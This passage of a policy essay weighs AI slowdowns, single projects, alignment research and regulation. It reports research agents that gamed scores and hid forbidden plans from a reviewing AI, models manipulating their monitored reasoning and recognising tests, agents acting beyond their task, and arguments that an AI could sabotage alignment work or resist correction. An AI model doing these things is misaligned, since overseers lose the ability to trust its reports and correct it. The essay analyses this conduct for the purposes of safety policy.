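On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If he is right, a company can be careful without its rivals' agreement, and competition is a weaker obstacle than Amodei suggests. But Meta was trailing, and Zuckerberg had an interest in avoiding limits that might stop it from catching up.

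Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told reporters in Paris in June 2025, well before the pacing debate, that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said and that people should develop AI in the open if they want it to be safe. Nvidia sells chips to many of the competing developers, so it has more to lose than most companies from a slowdown or a merger.

President Trump's opposition matters most, because the companies may need his government's help to coordinate legally. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump did sign a voluntary accord with six companies at the end of September. Amodei says it recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI.

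Trump's remark also supports Forethought's warning that slowing down could be politically harder for a project meant to beat China. The leaders of a project run by the US government would answer to a president who sees AI as a contest.

### How much the promises are worth

An offer to slow down if everyone else does costs a company nothing until everyone else agrees. Suppose a joint slowdown would cost the company $10 billion in profit, and it thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its rivals will accept. The offer's expected cost is then $200 million. If the resulting better standing with recruits, customers and politicians is worth more than that to the company, it will make the offer even if it cares nothing about safety. Trump's refusal lowered the chance of a deal, which lowered the expected cost of these offers.

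The offers may also serve the companies' interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

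Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress suits a leading company better than Pachocki's proposal for a fixed ceiling. If every developer halves its speed, a company that was six months ahead keeps the same lead in capability, and a rival needs twice as long to close it. Under a fixed ceiling, the leader reaches the limit first and stops, and the others catch up.

Self-interest cannot explain which companies supported a slowdown, because nearly all of them could gain something from one. A leader might want to protect its position, and a trailing company might hope that the leader will stop first. Musk's company was behind when he agreed with Amodei. Opponents such as Meta and Nvidia also have self-interested motives. The statements are better evidence that executives consider a slowdown respectable than of how much each wants one.

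Developers' conduct is stronger evidence, and some of it goes beyond what they had promised. OpenAI paused training twice, and Anthropic held back Mythos and delayed pretraining, all while their rivals kept working. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic had ruled out slowing down alone, but it also discloses a delay of more than a month. Competition evidently did not prevent every costly precaution.

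These delays were still much shorter than the time Amodei says he wants. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment. Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, and a year is almost nine times as long as six weeks. If Amodei would take the full year once rivals slowed down, competition accounts for most of the difference, but nothing Anthropic has done so far shows that it would.

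Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is the closest any company has come to having to honour a conditional offer. Both companies followed through, at least in part. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping research, so this is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would match a long pause.

### From slower rivals to no rivals

A developer whose rivals have slowed down still has rivals, unlike a single worldwide project. The table shows what each promise depends on and what would happen to it in such a project.

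| Promise | Who made it, and when | What it depends on | In a project with no rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop competing and help another project | OpenAI, 2018 | A careful rival is close to AGI | Never applies |
| Keep strict safeguards | OpenAI, April 2025 | Rivals do not release high-risk systems without them | The exception disappears |
| Pause when a model is too dangerous | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a significant lead | The condition is always met |
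| Limit the rate of progress | Amodei, September 2026 | Other companies do the same, and democracies keep their lead | Both conditions disappear |
| Withhold further scaling "as needed" | Pachocki, September 2026 | OpenAI's own judgment | Unchanged |
| Stay below a common limit | Pachocki, November 2026 | Other developers commit to it too | The project sets its own limit |
| Stop altogether | Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely | Unchanged |

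Having no rivals would remove several of the stated reasons for loosening safeguards or refusing to slow down. This is the strongest argument for a single project that these statements support. A project that covered only the West would help less, because Amodei's condition about China would remain, and OpenAI's exception would still apply if a Chinese developer released a dangerous model.

Rivals also help enforce promises to slow down. If Anthropic broke such an agreement, OpenAI could resume at full speed, and Anthropic would lose whatever it had hoped to gain. That threat gives even a selfish company a reason to keep its word. A lone project would face no such threat, so its limit would hold only if its leaders sincerely wanted it or an outside authority could enforce it.

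The leaders also have reasons to move fast that do not involve rivals. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he wants AI to cure other diseases. He also says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. So he would probably not have slowed a project with no rivals then either.

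Companies are also under pressure to pay for the chips they have already ordered. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, and must pay it however its business does. A merged project that inherited such contracts would still need revenue from customers to pay for them, even if it had no competitors.

AI companies can fall short even on safety promises that don't depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for its Superalignment team had no such condition, and the company reportedly provided far less than it promised.

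## Whether alignment lacks resources or knowledge

One of the people who described the Superalignment team's shortage of compute said it had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. By that account, more money would have paid for more alignment research. But a developer can pay the alignment tax only if someone knows how to make a very powerful system safe. Without that knowledge, a single project could raise safety's share of its research compute from 6 percent, Anthropic's figure for one week in July, to 30 percent and still not have a safe system.

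Alignment research could be short of compute and staff, leaving researchers unable to run promising experiments. It could be short of calendar time, because some work has to happen in sequence. For example, a team cannot correct a model's behaviour before it has trained the model and watched it work. Or it could be short of ideas, in which case extra people and months would mostly go into methods that fail on the most powerful systems. More money helps with compute and staff, and delay helps with calendar time, but neither is sure to produce ideas.

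### What five times the spending would buy

Suppose that a year's progress on alignment grows with spending as follows:

progress = spending^k

If k is 1, twice the spending gives twice the progress. If k is less than 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, perhaps because the best experiments already have funding. Raising the safety share from 6 to 30 percent would multiply safety spending by five. The table shows how much progress that would bring at three values of k.

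| k | Progress from five times the spending | Spending needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.6 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 4 times |
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 2.4 times |

For alignment research, k is unknown and probably differs between kinds of work. Researchers can run a hundred variants of a known training method at once on a hundred chips, so k may be close to 1 for that work. But ten times as many people might not develop a theory of how models behave in unfamiliar situations any sooner.

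In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, cheaper compute makes identical developers safer only if θ, the added difficulty of making more powerful systems safe, is below α/β, where α plays the same role as k. If β is 0.5, that limit is 0.6 when α is 0.3 and 1.6 when α is 0.8. Extra resources are therefore more likely to make developers less safe when safety work gives low returns.

The formula covers a fixed period and does not account for work that extra resources cannot speed up. Suppose a research programme has 12 months of work that must happen in sequence and another 24 months' worth that a larger team could share. The original team needs 36 months. With five times the resources it needs about 17 months, and with unlimited resources it still needs 12. A company with a six-month lead could not finish before its rival caught up, whatever it spent, but a project with no rivals could finish.

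### Evidence that more effort helps

Wen, Qiu, Leike (who proposed the three alignment taxes) and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. They gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers.

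*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger test, in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures. These included deception, compliance with harmful requests, privacy violations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score before trying again. The agents could not see the test questions or copy behaviour from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

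They scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they could test roughly 150 methods and learn from each result, while the people submitted ideas without seeing how they performed. The best of 150 noisy scores also partly reflects luck. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the people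 only 20 percent, but the 20 percent is the average for human proposals. The agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human one.

Being able to try again probably explains much of the difference. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. Experienced researchers' first attempts often failed, and the study did not allow second attempts.

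The agents needed few new ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on published work. Starting an agent from a human researcher's idea did not improve its results. But in one trial, agents closed 29 percent of the gap when they began with a literature review and 21 percent when they skipped it. The agents seem to have benefited from published ideas and contributed the labour of testing and refining them.

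This kind of work is also cheap. Each agent used about $4 worth of AI an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours used at most $960 worth, not counting the chips that trained the small models. *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was already spending more than $600 a day on running AI models, which would pay for 150 hours of one of these agents.

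The work would cost more on a frontier model, but an early trial was encouraging. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. This closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. A competing company could easily afford this, so the case for a single project must depend on safety work that is much more expensive or slower.

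When the agents working on sycophancy could not read each other's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23 to 17 percent. Rival companies that keep safety research secret may lose progress in the same way, and a merger could prevent that. But this was a single trial, and companies can publish safety research without merging.

### What the study could not test

All ten failures already had tests, which is why the researchers chose them. The paper's title therefore limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, though a version on Anthropic's blog has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. If a new kind of failure appears in a more powerful model, agents will have no score to improve until someone builds a test for it.

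Other failures may appear only when an AI system works alone for days. Agents can try hundreds of ideas when each takes 30 minutes to test, but far fewer when each takes a week. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, which is easier to measure. They did not check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a normal part of building a frontier model.

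### How useful extra time would be

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to be useful. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, both about how to build AI well and about what goes wrong.

The Hugging Face incident supports his view. Pachocki notes that OpenAI's agents respected a rule against manipulating people during the attack, but also acted outside their task and against the spirit of their training. The chatbots of 2023 could not have carried out such an attack, so researchers could not have learned from them where the training would fail.

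If the lessons come from the models, however, a long pause will eventually stop producing them. Suppose the first six months of studying a model produce one unit of insight, and each further six months produce half as much as the six before. Studying one model for two years would then produce about 1.9 units, while studying four successively stronger models for six months each would produce 4. On these assumptions, a project should spread its delays over several generations of models. But if the next generation might cause a catastrophe, the extra insight would not be worth the risk of building it.

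A complete halt to capability research could also slow some alignment work. Pachocki says concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been tied to progress in AI overall. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers is an alignment method that was also key to building the first AI assistants. Developers could not monitor models' written reasoning until they had built models that reason in writing.

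Alignment work can also speed up capabilities. thezvi, commenting on Pachocki's essay, points out that AI that automates alignment research looks very similar to AI that improves its own successors. OpenAI is pursuing both, and Pachocki says it has put off making its models better at mathematics research because these two goals seem more urgent. A single project that spent its extra year building an automated alignment researcher might therefore bring recursive self-improvement closer.

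Amodei and thezvi disagree about how much careful work can achieve. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. thezvi describes this as a belief in operational excellence combined with moderate caution. He accepts that, in practice, safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why Anthropic could build much more powerful AI safely, or how it would find out if it couldn't. If thezvi is right, a developer could work diligently for an extra year and still not learn whether its next model was safe.

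People who want to reduce the danger also disagree about whether to fund alignment research or efforts to slow AI down. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this on LessWrong and say they convinced each other on many points. Each option makes the other more valuable, since an extra year achieves little if nobody uses it for research, and some research needs the extra time.

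### Evidence that ideas are short

Pachocki says the two main ways to train a model to be aligned both have serious weaknesses. A developer can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually by having another AI judge the model's actions against written principles. This works well on average, but it depends on the training having covered situations like those the model later encounters. A developer can also shape the model's character through its pretraining data, as *Alignment Pretraining* does. But if the developer then trains the model hard enough on very difficult goals, the model may learn to bend its principles to reach them.

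He says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training to new situations, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks checking whether alignment has worked is currently arguably even more important than the methods for achieving it.

OpenAI's main way of checking is to monitor the model's written reasoning. The company tries not to reward or punish the reasoning during training, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, for three reasons:

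- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Improved pretraining makes them more capable without any written reasoning.

Part of this problem may be that making models easier to monitor also makes them less capable, which a developer with no rivals could perhaps accept. thezvi feared that misunderstandings about OpenAI's newest models could start a race to the bottom on monitoring, which could not happen between companies if there were only one project. Pachocki doesn't consider the problems insurmountable. He suggests combining written reasoning with monitors that examine activity inside the model. He also says that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of long-running work at OpenAI. Known approaches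 are evidently still producing gains, though he doubts that they will keep up.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, is much more pessimistic. It argues that no known method would keep a system aligned once it was far more intelligent than people. Training selects for behaviour that looks good to the people or programs judging it, and systems with very different aims can behave equally well while they are being judged. Developers can correct their mistakes with weak systems, but a superhuman system with the wrong aims might prevent this, so their method would have to work the first time, under conditions they could not fully test beforehand. MIRI has shifted its efforts from technical research towards persuading governments to halt the development of such systems.

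Test scores from small models cannot refute this argument, because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. But the argument also cannot establish that nobody will find a method that works, since MIRI could be right about every method known today and wrong about what another ten years of research would produce.

If people are short of ideas, AI might supply them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this could fail. The AI could sabotage the research. People and AI could fail to find a solution and know that they had failed. Or the research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident that its system was aligned. The paper concentrates on the third because much alignment research is hard for people to check.

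Suppose reviewers miss a serious flaw in one of every 20 findings, and the case for a model's safety depends on ten findings. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten findings are sound is about 60 percent. Producing ten times as many findings would not raise that chance, so the project would have to spend the money on better checking instead. If the AI made the same mistake throughout its work, repeating its checks would not help much.

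Anthropic's agents also cheated occasionally, and Chen and colleagues detected it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Pachocki says this kind of evidence is becoming less reliable.

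### What each shortage would mean for a single project

If alignment mainly lacks compute and staff, a merger would help only a little unless the project also raised the safety share. If five companies that each give safety 6 percent of their research compute merged, the combined project would still give it 6 percent. Its researchers could share results and avoid duplicating work, but a large gain would require a much larger safety share and a fairly high k.

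The case for a single project is strongest if alignment lacks calendar time, because competing developers can't get more time by spending more. Suppose progress is proportional to the time available multiplied by yearly spending^k. A project that can work for two years instead of one would then double its progress at the same yearly spending. Spending five times as much for one year would achieve the same only if k were at least 0.43. A merger of only the Western companies would have less time, since Amodei estimates that their lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

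If ideas are the main shortage, forecasts of what delay could achieve are too optimistic, including Gan's assumption that a 12-month pause would nearly halve the risk of catastrophe. A merger could even make ideas harder to find. If five companies each pursued a different approach with a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 41 percent. A merged project that backed only one approach would have a 10 percent chance. The project could avoid this by funding several independent teams, but its leaders would have to keep funding approaches they did not believe in. Variety can easily disappear, as it did when the automated researchers mostly settled on whatever method already dominated the literature.

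If MIRI is right, neither more spending nor a year or two of delay would make a superhuman system safe. The alignment tax would then be close to its maximum, and a single project's only advantage would be that it could more easily refuse to build the system.

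## Rules that bind every developer as an alternative to a single project

A single project removes R, the loss to less careful rivals, by removing the rivals. A law could remove R by requiring every developer to take the same precautions, so that none falls behind by taking them. Such a legal minimum is called a regulatory floor.

A floor can also require measures that a single project would skip, such as the earlier example, which costs $50 million but is worth only $40 million to the developer.

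The hypothetical developer with no rival spent 11 percent of its resources on safety and left a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. If the law made two competing developers spend 35 percent each, the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe would be about 1.8 percent, even if neither cared about outsiders. A single project under the same law would leave a risk of 0.9 percent. The law accounts for most of the reduction in risk, but only because the regulator picked 35 percent, the right figure for someone who counts the harm to outsiders.

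### A floor in the two-team race

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is ahead by D can hold a safety level of D/e, where e is enmity. If the law forbids any level below m, the trailing team can no longer cut its own safety enough to overtake a leader whose safety is m + D or lower. The leader can therefore hold the higher of m + D and D/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety without a floor is 0.4. A floor of 0.7 raises it to 0.9 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 10 percent. A floor of 0.1 would allow a safety of only 0.3, less than the 0.4 the leader could hold anyway, so in this race the floor has to be above 0.2 to make a difference. But if the leader expected its rival to drop all precautions, even a floor of 0.1 would help, raising the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.3.

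All of this depends on the law binding both teams. The table shows the chance of disaster when it binds both and when it binds only the leader.

| Race | No floor | Floor of 0.7 for both teams | Floor of 0.7 for the leader only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.2, enmity of 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 50%, and the trailing team wins |
| Lead of 0.5, enmity of 1 | 50% | 0% | 80%, and the trailing team wins |

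In the last column, the law sets a floor of 0.7 on the leader's safety, so the trailing team wins by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5 in one race and 0.2 in the other. In the race with the larger lead, this is more dangerous than having no law. That race resembles one between a developer bound by national law and a hostile foreign rival. The problem arises only if the floor is higher than the safety level the leader could have kept against that rival without the law, so a low enough floor or a large enough lead would avoid it.

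### When regulation helps and when it costs too much

Armstrong's model assumes that speed is useful only for winning. If faster progress also benefits people, a safety floor can do more harm than good. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled this in *To regulate or not*, where companies race towards a large prize and gradually copy whichever strategy earns most. A company that ignores safety moves v times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings.

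Suppose the prize is close and far larger than anything a company earns along the way. Two safe companies expect half the prize each. Two unsafe ones also expect half each, but they get it v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. The companies are therefore better off if everyone is safe when

1 > v(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/v.

Companies do not necessarily end up there, because an unsafe company that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Over one meeting with a safe rival and one with an unsafe rival, it wins three half-prizes at v times the speed, while a safe company wins one. Safety spreads through the population only when

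1 > 3v(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/(3v).

Between the two thresholds, everyone would gain from safety, but the race discourages companies from pursuing it. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and it is where regulation helps.

| Speed of an unsafe company | Regulation costs more than it gains | Regulation helps | Regulation changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Risk below 9% | 9% to 70% | Above 70% |
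| 1.5 times | Risk below 33% | 33% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 3 times | Risk below 67% | 67% to 89% | Above 89% |

With more than two companies, the dilemma zone grows until companies no longer choose safety by themselves at any level of risk, so more of the possible races need regulation. If the prize is far away, the paper finds that companies are sometimes more careful than is good for them, and that a regulator would then do better to encourage risk.

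The left-hand column is not grounds for reassurance about catastrophes, because the paper measures welfare by the companies' own average earnings. Even its version with shared setbacks shares them only among the companies in the race. Suppose each setback also did outsiders ten times as much harm as a safe company earns. If skipping safety made a company 1.5 times as fast, safety would then be better for society whenever the risk was above about 4 percent, instead of 33 percent.

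The right-hand column may also be too optimistic. The volunteers in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han played a version of this game with the same speed advantage of 1.5 and maximum risks of 10, 60 and 90 percent, one in each zone. At 90 percent, where the theory predicts that companies will be careful without any help, people still chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. A rule might have protected them from their own mistakes.

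### What developers had to do at the end of 2026

No law in force in December 2026 required developers to devote a set share of their compute to safety or to wait a fixed time before using a new model.

The EU AI Act comes closest to setting a minimum safety standard for every developer. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the serious risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, and it can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company earning revenue at Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

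California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents (Amodei, 2026). Amodei supported all three. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that stricter rules might have produced paperwork and missed the real risks, because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take.

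California's law also makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, but each developer writes its own, which in the race model would mean each team choosing its own m. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary accord that creates no new legal requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee it all. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement names no common auditor or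 testing method, so each company can choose the auditor and the test that suit it.

The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. These are the companies' own standards, and a company that misses a date faces embarrassment but no fine.

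| Measure | Must a developer spend on safety? | Must it delay? | Must it report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, on testing, reducing risks and security | Only if the Commission orders it | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Only what its own framework promises | Only if its own framework does | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Mainly on disclosure | No fixed wait | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Mainly on disclosure | No fixed wait | Yes |
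| White House accord | It has promised to, on monitoring and audits | No | To its own board |

A federal law may still follow. The accord says that turning its measures into law might eventually make sense, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections could lead to new efforts to write AI safety rules, although Trump opposes broad restrictions.

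### Amodei's five principles

By June 2026 Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted frontier models to go through technical testing, as aircraft do, and a government to be able to block or reverse a release. In his November essay he set out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest account of them.

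1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, as well as when they release it, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors have.
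4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety.

Only the wait is given as a number. Amodei leaves the thresholds to a qualified agency, so the fifth principle could be the strictest or the weakest of the five.

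The wait is four to six times as long as the 14 days that Anthropic is trying voluntarily. Few companies would accept that alone, but if all of them do, their order stays roughly the same. It could still change somewhat, because the wait can slow the leader more. In a 60-day wait, a leader whose new model would double the speed of its research loses 60 days of extra progress, while a trailing company whose new model would speed up its research by 10 percent loses only about six.

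Some people think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would be the strictest possible minimum standard, and it would bind a single project as much as five companies.

### Pachocki's limits as a shared rule

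Pachocki's proposed limits on perplexity are similar to Amodei's fifth principle but add a measurement. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he wants an industry standard for the first limit, and later a framework for successive ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that in September he had also said he wanted auditors, governments or international organisations to back shared safety requirements.

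OpenAI's history suggests that a legal limit based on perplexity alone would work poorly. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress.

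The measure also gets harder to use as models improve. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, one of Pachocki's own reservations is that text has an unknown amount of randomness that no model can predict. As scores approach the level set by that randomness, smaller improvements will mean larger leaps in ability. Regulators would have to space the limits ever more closely without knowing how close scores were to that level.

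### A cap on compute for capability research

The AI Futures Project would regulate the inputs to AI progress instead. Dean and Larsen propose that companies spend no more than 15 percent of their compute on capability research from January 2027, and that auditors check the disclosures described earlier. They roughly estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration they expect once AI does most AI research, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

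In the example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capability research, so capping that research at 15 percent would cut it by about three-quarters. In a slightly looser version, capability research falls to 19 percent. Research that does not improve capability and the classifiers that check for misuse each rise from 4 to 11 percent. Serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, which takes about 70 percent of the freed compute.

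A cap on capability research therefore doesn't set a minimum for safety spending. A company could comply while using every freed chip to serve customers. But the revenue from those customers also makes the cap less costly than it first looks. A developer that would never volunteer to cut its own research might accept a rule that cut everyone's and left it with more to sell.

### Capture, and minimums that become maximums

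Regulating frontier developers requires people who understand frontier AI, and most of those people work for the developers. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects to such rules in a post reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. He also thinks the rules let established companies with plenty of lawyers write the terms and shut out newcomers.

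The worry that rules would keep out newcomers is weaker than the worry that developers would influence the officials who write them. Amodei's rules would not apply to a small company until it reached the frontier, and the cost of training a frontier model keeps out far more competitors than legal costs do. As for influence, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that OpenAI proposed, and found that it specified preemption, a federal law barring states from making their own, much more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors the system would need. A federal law on those lines could override state laws at once and leave their replacement for later.

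Preemption is also the most direct way to turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Amodei wants any federal law to primarily set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they have complied with the law. thezvi agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Companies could still treat the legal minimum as enough. A developer that now publishes a thorough report to impress recruits may gain less from it once every rival has to publish one. In the two-team race, the leader exceeds the minimum only because it can give up some of its lead. Two teams with equal capabilities would both do only the minimum. If regulators never raise it, the minimum could therefore be lower than what the best developers would have done anyway, though still higher than what the worst would have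 done.

### Evasion

A developer can satisfy a rule without becoming safer. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they wanted to, and says the same of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and use another in practice.

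Waits and caps have a different weakness. Both exempt safety work, so somebody has to decide what counts as safety work. Anthropic currently decides for itself during its 14-day wait. Under a law, an auditor would decide, but the auditor would make mistakes. Dean and Larsen hope to achieve a 6 percent error. If that is a fraction of all compute, a company under a 15 percent cap could be using 21 percent of its compute for capability research, 40 percent more than the law allows.

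Amodei thinks limits on training compute, or on using AI to improve AI, may be easier to get around than tests of how a model behaves, according to NDTV Profit. That is a reason to prefer his thresholds to a cap. But tests are also flawed, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Using several kinds of rule at once would make cheating harder, but it would require more inspectors and paperwork.

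A single project would also have these problems, because it would have the same reasons to call capability research "safety" if its funders wanted speed.

### Agreements without a law

Companies could try to agree on minimum safety standards themselves, but they would face the antitrust problem that Felstead raised. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei suggests limited new exemptions for safety.

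A statute avoids this difficulty because companies that obey the law have not made an agreement with each other. Antitrust authorities could still block a merger into a single project, which would leave the country with no competition at the frontier.

Congress might not need to pass a new law. The AI Futures Project, which made the case for starting with domestic rules in *How to pace the US frontier*, thinks the US government could already require pacing with little preparation. A reader of its blog replied that no law allows this and that passing one would take too long. The June order that took two of Anthropic's models offline shows that the government can sometimes stop a particular model under existing powers. Limiting the speed of research at every company for a year is a much larger step, and companies would probably challenge it in court.

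### Foreign rivals

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, including colleagues of Amodei, signed the July statement, which describes every company and country as under pressure not to slow down alone.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for Forethought, Parrack (2026) concludes that the United States could give up some speed in AI research for safety and still keep pace with China. The American lead in research is only a few months, but the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

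He adds that going slower may delay developers less than it seems. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of them. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one company's bad year, during which OpenAI still released one of the strongest models in the world. Parrack also argues that a lead is worth little if China can steal the models, so time spent on security uses up some of the lead but also protects it.

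His figures allow a test of the 15 percent cap. If 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the speed, speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so k in the earlier formula is about 0.5. Suppose the Chinese developer spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research, like the company in Dean and Larsen's example, while the American one obeys the cap. The table shows the American developer's research speed relative to the Chinese developer's.

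| Situation | American speed compared with Chinese |
|---|---|
| An American company has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart | 0.9 times |
| Export controls fail, and that advantage shrinks to a third | 0.5 times |
| China pools all its compute, and five equal American companies stay separate | 0.6 times |
| China pools all its compute, and the Americans merge | 1.5 times |

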